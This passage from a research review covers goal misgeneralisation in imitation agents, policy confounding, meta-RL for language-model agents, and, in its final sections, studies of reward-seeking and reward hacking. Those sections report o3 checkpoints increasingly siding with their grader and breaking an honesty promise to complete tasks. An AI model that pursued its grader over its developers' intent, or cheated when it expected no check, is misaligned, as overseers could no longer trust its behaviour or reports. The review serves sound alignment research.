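As in the box example, a very small prior probability would be enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the partner being always wrong, and an agent following a correct partner strays into a wrong sphere on 5% of its visits. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is wrong by 20, so after three in a row the probability is about 89%. But every partner in training was right, so the prior is zero and penalties cannot raise it. A penalty in training could only mean that the agent had strayed, and the best response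 was usually to keep following.

The activity of one unit in the agent's memory hints at this. The unit becomes active when the agent enters a sphere, and a penalty weakens that activity when the agent is alone but not when the partner is present. This observation covers only one unit in a few episodes, so it does not establish how the agent makes its decisions.

The training schedule also kept the agent dependent on its partner. The team measured this dependence by

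$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

$E$ is the expert's score. The agent's scores are $A_{\text{full}}$ with the expert present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ with the expert present for the first half, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ without the expert. The metric is about 0.75 for an agent that only follows, about 1 for one that also remembers, and about 0 for one that doesn't need the expert.

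In a small, empty world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to find the order by experiment. The journal version of the work, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), reports that the agent then used the order more efficiently than the bot.

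The agent Shah and colleagues tested did not reach this last stage. Its training made the worlds harder when CT was high and easier when CT was low, which kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85. The researchers did this to keep the partner useful, because they wanted to study learning from others.

### Habits that create their own cues

In the sphere game, the designers made the partner reliable. An agent can also create a spurious cue through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

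One example is a maze with a green and a purple goal at the far end. A signal at the start shows which goal is correct, and the agent has to remember it. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one and -0.1 for every step. The agent learns to take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. It can then tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle pushes the agent onto the other route, and it heads for the wrong goal.

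The correlation between location and signal exists only because the agent always takes the same routes. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$ that the agent uses, such as its location. The policy $\pi$ confounds these features if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\;\neq\;R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same kind of difference appears in the next state. The left-hand side is the reward in the states with these features that the policy actually reaches. The right-hand side covers every possible state with these features, including the upper route after a purple signal. The habits of a data collector mislead encoders in offline meta-RL in a similar way, but here the agent's own policy is the source.

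Suau and colleagues found that agents trained with PPO first improved in the icy maze, then got worse as they settled into fixed routes. DQN, a method that learns from a store of past experience, avoided this with a store of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000, which soon held only recent, similar routes. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also protected PPO in the maze but did not help enough in a second problem.

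*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) offers a partial remedy based on the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(\Phi(s))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(\Phi(s))$ is the average return over the states that look the same to the agent.

Suppose 95% of visits to a cell on the upper route come after a green signal, and the agent always goes to the green goal. Ignoring the cost of steps, its return is 1 on those visits and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.9. If training uses the raw returns, the common case has 19 times as much influence as the rare one. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 0.1 and −1.9, so the two cases have equal influence, and the agent has a reason to keep using the signal.

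In the experiments, agents trained on advantages performed well in training and when forced off their usual routes. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect and may explain the earlier failures. Suau tested only three small grid problems built to show policy confounding, and does not claim that the method guarantees that agents learn the right features.

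These remedies would not be enough for the sphere game. They expose the agent to more of the states that its training environment allows, but the partner is always right in that environment. Policy confounding may still make the problem worse, because an agent that follows well rarely enters a wrong sphere and so gets little practice responding to penalties.

### A wrong goal or a missing ability

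Alignment researchers distinguish two kinds of failure on a new task. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent stops acting competently. Shah and colleagues produced this by turning the agent's observations upside down, which left it stuck near the top of the map. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues something its designers did not intend. When paired with the anti-expert, the agent still navigated around obstacles and kept up with its partner. This can do more harm than acting incompetently, as the negative returns show. The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* notes that this behaviour involved "no coaxing", whereas researchers often design such examples deliberately.

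Their definition requires the agent to have the abilities needed for the intended goal, meaning that a little further training would let it perform the task well. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal, here imitating the demonstration. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

The second condition clearly holds, but the first is doubtful when the partner is wrong from the start. The agent then has to find the order by experiment, which it fails to do when alone. Shah and colleagues credit it with the ability to move through the world and imitate another agent, but not to learn the order from rewards. The agent in the small world did learn to experiment with further training, but this is only indirect evidence that the final agent could quickly learn to do the same. The anti-expert test therefore seems to show both an inability to experiment and competent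 pursuit of the wrong goal.

The episode in which the partner first follows the correct order and then a wrong one is a clearer case of goal misgeneralisation. By halfway, the agent has seen the correct order and can repeat it if the partner leaves. It could therefore keep scoring without experimenting, yet it follows the partner into the wrong spheres. However, the wrong demonstration may have overwritten its memory of the correct one, and the evidence is a single plotted episode, so a larger test of this kind would be useful.

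The behaviour can also be described without calling the goal wrong. An agent that pursued reward but was certain that its partner knew the order would act the same way. The two descriptions lead to different predictions if the agent receives convincing evidence against the partner, but no evidence can convince an agent that gives zero probability to the partner being wrong. The experiments do show that the agent gives the partner's route priority over its own rewards.

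### Changing the partners in training

The partner was already absent for part of each training episode, which taught the agent to remember demonstrations but not to check them. In the small world, the same method eventually led to independent experiments. Even then, a CT near 0 would not show that the agent could resist a wrong partner, because CT only compares the agent's score with a correct expert to its score with no expert.

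A more direct change is to train with partners that are sometimes wrong. The team suggests using noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that the agent learns when to copy and when to explore. The differing objectives matter more here, because the agent already copes with noisy movements and a noisy expert still shows the right order on average. Noise alone therefore gives the agent little reason to stop copying.

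The incentive to check the partner could be strong even if wrong partners were rare. An agent that always follows earns about 24 points with a correct partner and about −22 with an anti-expert, so one anti-expert in every 20 episodes would lower its average by 2.3 points. Checking loses almost no reward, because the agent receives its rewards while it follows. It can follow at first and start experimenting after a few penalties. With too many wrong partners early in training, though, the agent might learn only to avoid the spheres, as agents with no useful partner did. Introducing wrong partners after the agent has learned to follow would probably be safer.

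Evidence from a simpler problem supports this kind of variety. Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with Coinrun. In that experiment, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the end, and they usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agents to collect it anywhere. But the designers knew to vary the coin's position, and a developer may not think to vary a partner's honesty until an agent has failed.

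Another approach is to choose training tasks by regret, as prioritised level replay does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average return can leave an agent with the wrong goal, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret cannot. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied tasks, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes. In the sphere game, an agent that always follows its partner would have very high regret when paired with an anti-expert, so a regret-based method should select anti-experts often, provided the designer had included such partners among the tasks it can generate.

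## Language-model agents trained to adapt across attempts

The agent in the sphere game never learned to experiment, because its partner always knew the order. Language models that act as agents often fail to experiment even without a partner to follow. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning on single attempts, so a model gains nothing by using an attempt to find something out. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply meta-RL to this problem. Their method, LaMer, treats several attempts at one task as a single trial:

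1. The model reads a text description of the current state and writes its actions.
2. If the attempt fails, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The task restarts from the same state, and the model's context now includes the earlier attempts and reflections.
4. The trial ends at the first success or after three attempts.

The weights stay fixed during a trial, so the model adapts through the accumulated text, which plays the same role as the hidden state in RL². The outer loop trains the model on its own rewards, whereas algorithm distillation trains a model to imitate recordings of another algorithm.

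### Credit for what a failed attempt reveals

In ordinary training, an action earns credit only for rewards in the same attempt. LaMer adds the returns of later attempts:

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full return of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, between 0 and 1, makes later attempts count for less. LaMer also trains the model to write useful reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

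The default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6, so a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Suppose a model can either guess, which succeeds 30% of the time and teaches it nothing, or spend the first attempt exploring, after which each attempt succeeds 90% of the time. Over three attempts, guessing is worth $0.3+0.7\times0.6\times0.3+0.7^2\times0.36\times0.3\approx0.48$, and exploring is worth $0.6\times0.9+0.1\times0.36\times0.9\approx0.57$. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.3$, guessing is worth 0.38 and exploring 0.28, so guessing becomes the better choice.

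Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text versions of several problems. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. In Minesweeper, it deduces which cells hide mines, and in WebShop, it looks for a product in a simulated online shop. For each task, LaMer trained on eight trials of three attempts and ordinary RL on 24 separate attempts, so both used the same number. LaMer's success rate was higher than ordinary RL's by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop.

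Models trained with ordinary RL gained little from extra attempts. On Minesweeper, a model trained with RLOO, a standard method, solved 48.8% of boards at the first attempt and 51.6% within three. If every board had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 87% within three, so it evidently solved some boards almost every time and the rest almost never. Asking an untrained model to reflect between attempts also helped little. Its success rate rose from 5.5% to 9.8% over three attempts, while the rate for a model that simply tried again rose from 4.5% to 8.6%. The model seems to need training before its reflections help much.

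LaMer also outperformed ordinary RL on harder tasks and on types of task left out of training. This is evidence that what it learned transfers, but the comparison doesn't show how much performance dropped from the training tasks to the new ones.

It is also unclear how general the adaptation is. Each attempt restarts from the same state, so a Minesweeper agent can do better on its second attempt just by remembering where it hit a mine. The LessWrong objection to Dark Room, where an agent only had to remember the goal's location, also applies here. Sokoban is better evidence, because the agent sees the whole board from the start and a failed attempt can only reveal a flaw in its plan. An experimenter could learn more by giving the model reflections from a different board, which is easy because the reflections are ordinary text.

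### Repeated attempts that are too much alike

Retrying helps only if the model does something different the next time. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary RL can make a model's attempts less varied. They compare Pass@1, the success rate of the model's single most probable attempt, with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds. Pass@k measures how varied the model's behaviour is rather than how well it adapts, because nothing carries over between these attempts.

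The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an even smaller model, after up to 1,000 training steps. Each cell shows Pass@1, then Pass@8, in per cent. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The last two rows use Chen and colleagues' remedies.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3, then 47.3 | 17.2, then 49.2 | 1.6, then 11.3 |
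| Ordinary RL | 25.6, then 34.0 | 22.1, then 30.7 | 0.0, then 0.0 |
| RL with clearer state descriptions | 52.7, then 53.9 | 27.6, then 34.8 | 39.1, then 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8, then 69.5 | 70.9, then 75.0 | 59.6, then 94.9 |

On Sokoban, seven extra attempts raised the untrained model's success rate by 31 points. After ordinary RL, the same number of extra attempts raised it by only about 8. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. The training still helps when only one attempt is allowed, but an agent that keeps repeating the same failed plan has little to learn from.

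The collapse varied by environment and model. On FrozenLake, Pass@8 fell for all four small models that Chen and colleagues trained. On Sokoban, it rose for two of them and hardly changed for a third. In WebShop and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, both measures rose.

Chen and colleagues think the difference depends on how familiar the model is with the text that describes each state. They measure familiarity by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between when predicting each piece of text. A Sokoban board written as a string of symbols had a perplexity of 164, although each cell can take only seven values. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets lowered it to about 20.

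The full remedy, SPA, adds a stage before reinforcement learning. The untrained model plays the game, and at each step it describes the current state and predicts the next one. The developer replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true states, then fine-tunes the model on the corrected text, so the model learns how the game works before it starts learning from rewards.

The clearer descriptions alone account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA adds to Pass@1 on Sokoban, but only about 5 of 49 on FrozenLake, where learning to predict the next state matters much more. For a model with three billion weights, though, the descriptions lowered Pass@1 on Sokoban from 31.4% to 26.2%. Rewarding accurate predictions during RL was less effective than SPA, reaching a Pass@1 of 44.5% on Sokoban with the smaller model. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra reward interferes with the main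 one.

SPA let this model overtake the much larger GPT-OSS-20B, which did not have the same training, on Sokoban with a single attempt (59.8% to 45.8%). With eight attempts, GPT-OSS-20B was still ahead (84.4% to 69.5%).

The "new environments" in the paper's title are new relative to the text the model was originally trained on. Chen and colleagues use the same games for reinforcement learning and for testing. The fall in Pass@8 is therefore evidence that training narrows the model's behaviour within a game. That narrowing could make meta-overfitting worse, but the result doesn't measure the gap in performance between training tasks and new ones.

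### Training in one environment and testing in three others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured transfer between whole environments, each containing many tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Each run lasted 150 steps. They averaged success rates over the last four checkpoints and ran every experiment with three seeds. In their preliminary experiments, success rose in the training environment but fell in the others.

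They then looked for features of the training environment that were associated with better transfer. State richness is the amount of information the agent has to process at each step. Planning complexity estimates how hard the goal is to reach, based on how often an untrained policy reaches it and in how many steps. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld but has laboratory experiments instead of household tasks.

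| Training environment | State richness | Planning complexity | Performance in the other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | High |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | High |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | Medium |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | Low |

Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did. But with only four environments, many pairs of features could produce the same ranking, so the results don't establish that these two features are responsible.

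The evidence is stronger for state richness because Liu and colleagues changed it directly. During training, they added small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations without changing the task. This consistently improved performance in the other environments. They did not run a similar experiment on planning complexity.

Liu and colleagues argue that adding irrelevant text helps because richer states force the model to pick out what matters for the task, a skill it can use elsewhere. The method probably doesn't work by preventing memorisation. Like ordinary data augmentation, it changes the input and keeps the right answer. In the box example, adding random remarks to every observation would leave the wall colour just as informative, so an agent that reads the colour would still earn the most reward.

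The test measures forgetting as well as adaptation. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. One was trained with 20 steps of RL in WebShop, and the other on examples of successful behaviour in SciWorld together with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. So the models had encountered some of the "unseen" environments before the main training run, and these were unseen only in that run.

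Training on examples before RL helped the model keep its skills in the environments the examples covered, even when RL took place elsewhere, but the model got much worse in environments they left out. Letting it reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, although this didn't always improve results in the training environment.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

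Varied training is meant to produce strategies that work in many environments, but some of these strategies are undesirable. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that decides against cheating on a programming test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour looks fine as long as it expects a competent grader, but Meinke argues that it would misbehave once it predicted that the grader was absent or easy to fool.

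Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, which gives researchers a common basis for testing arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

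An earlier and separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Puria (2026) summarises its assumptions in *Puria's Shortform*. An AI model can act on different motivations, each of which leads to certain behaviour. When a behaviour earns high reward, the model gets better at it, and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of the others. Both effects carry over to other environments to the extent that those environments are similar.

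A simple case with these features can be worked out by hand. Suppose training divides its time equally between $M$ environments. In each one, the model can use a local skill that works only there, a general strategy that works everywhere, or neither. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0. The model chooses between them with probabilities proportional to $e^{v}$, $e^{u}$ and 1. The score $u$ is the same in every environment, while each environment has its own $v$. Following the gradient of the average reward changes the scores at the rates

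$$\frac{du}{dt}=p_G\,p_0,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{p_L\,p_0}{M},$$

where $p_G$, $p_L$ and $p_0$ are the current probabilities of the general strategy, the local skill and neither. The factor $1/M$ appears because only that share of the training takes place in any one environment. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating from the starting scores $u_0$ and $v_0$ gives

$$e^{-u_0}-e^{-u}=M\left(e^{-v_0}-e^{-v}\right).$$

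Training keeps raising both scores until one of them grows without limit. The general strategy wins if

$$\frac{e^{u_0}}{e^{v_0}}>\frac1M.$$

The left-hand side is how likely the general strategy is at the start relative to a local skill. To take over with one environment, the general strategy has to start out more likely than the local skill, but with 1,000 environments it can start out almost 1,000 times less likely. The boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight boundary in its own toy model. This is a long-run result, and with limited training a very rare strategy may not have time to grow.

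By the same calculation, variety favours reward-seeking over narrow skills but gives it no advantage over following the user's intentions, which is also a general strategy. If two general strategies earn the same reward, both improve at the full rate, so $M$ cancels out and the one that was more likely at the start wins. Any advantage for reward-seeking over following the user's intentions has to come from elsewhere, such as from graders that reward the wrong thing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a larger family of motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

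Adding environments would not remove reward-seeking once it had appeared, because every training environment has a grader. Similarly, new worlds gave the agent in the sphere game no reason to stop following its partner.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

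They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These documents might state that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style. If $R_1$ is the rate when the grader rewards that style and $R_2$ is the rate when users prefer it, the measure is

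$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The documents must give the grader and the users opposite preferences, because in early tests that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others shared it. Fine-tuning also has an advantage over stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

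Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results stayed flat or changed much less.

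In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
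|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early model and about 68 for the late model. The late model was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. The absolute rates are less informative than the differences because both sets of documents made the early model break far fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

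Reward hacking and reward-seeking were also connected in practice. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reward-seeking grew during one training run, but these results don't show that the variety of environments caused the growth. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of the run and did not vary the number of environments. Longer training also makes a model more capable, and a more capable model may be better at working out that a grader exists and what it rewards.

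The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the model may have had less information about how it was graded.

Training across attempts could add to the pressure towards reward-seeking. A model that reflects on why its last attempt failed also practises working out what counts as success, which the grader determines during training. Jiang and colleagues did not test LaMer for reward-seeking. An experiment could train models with and without retries, on few and on many environments, with the same total compute, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' measure to each. This would test the hypothesis about variety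 directly and show whether learning from failed attempts has a separate effect.
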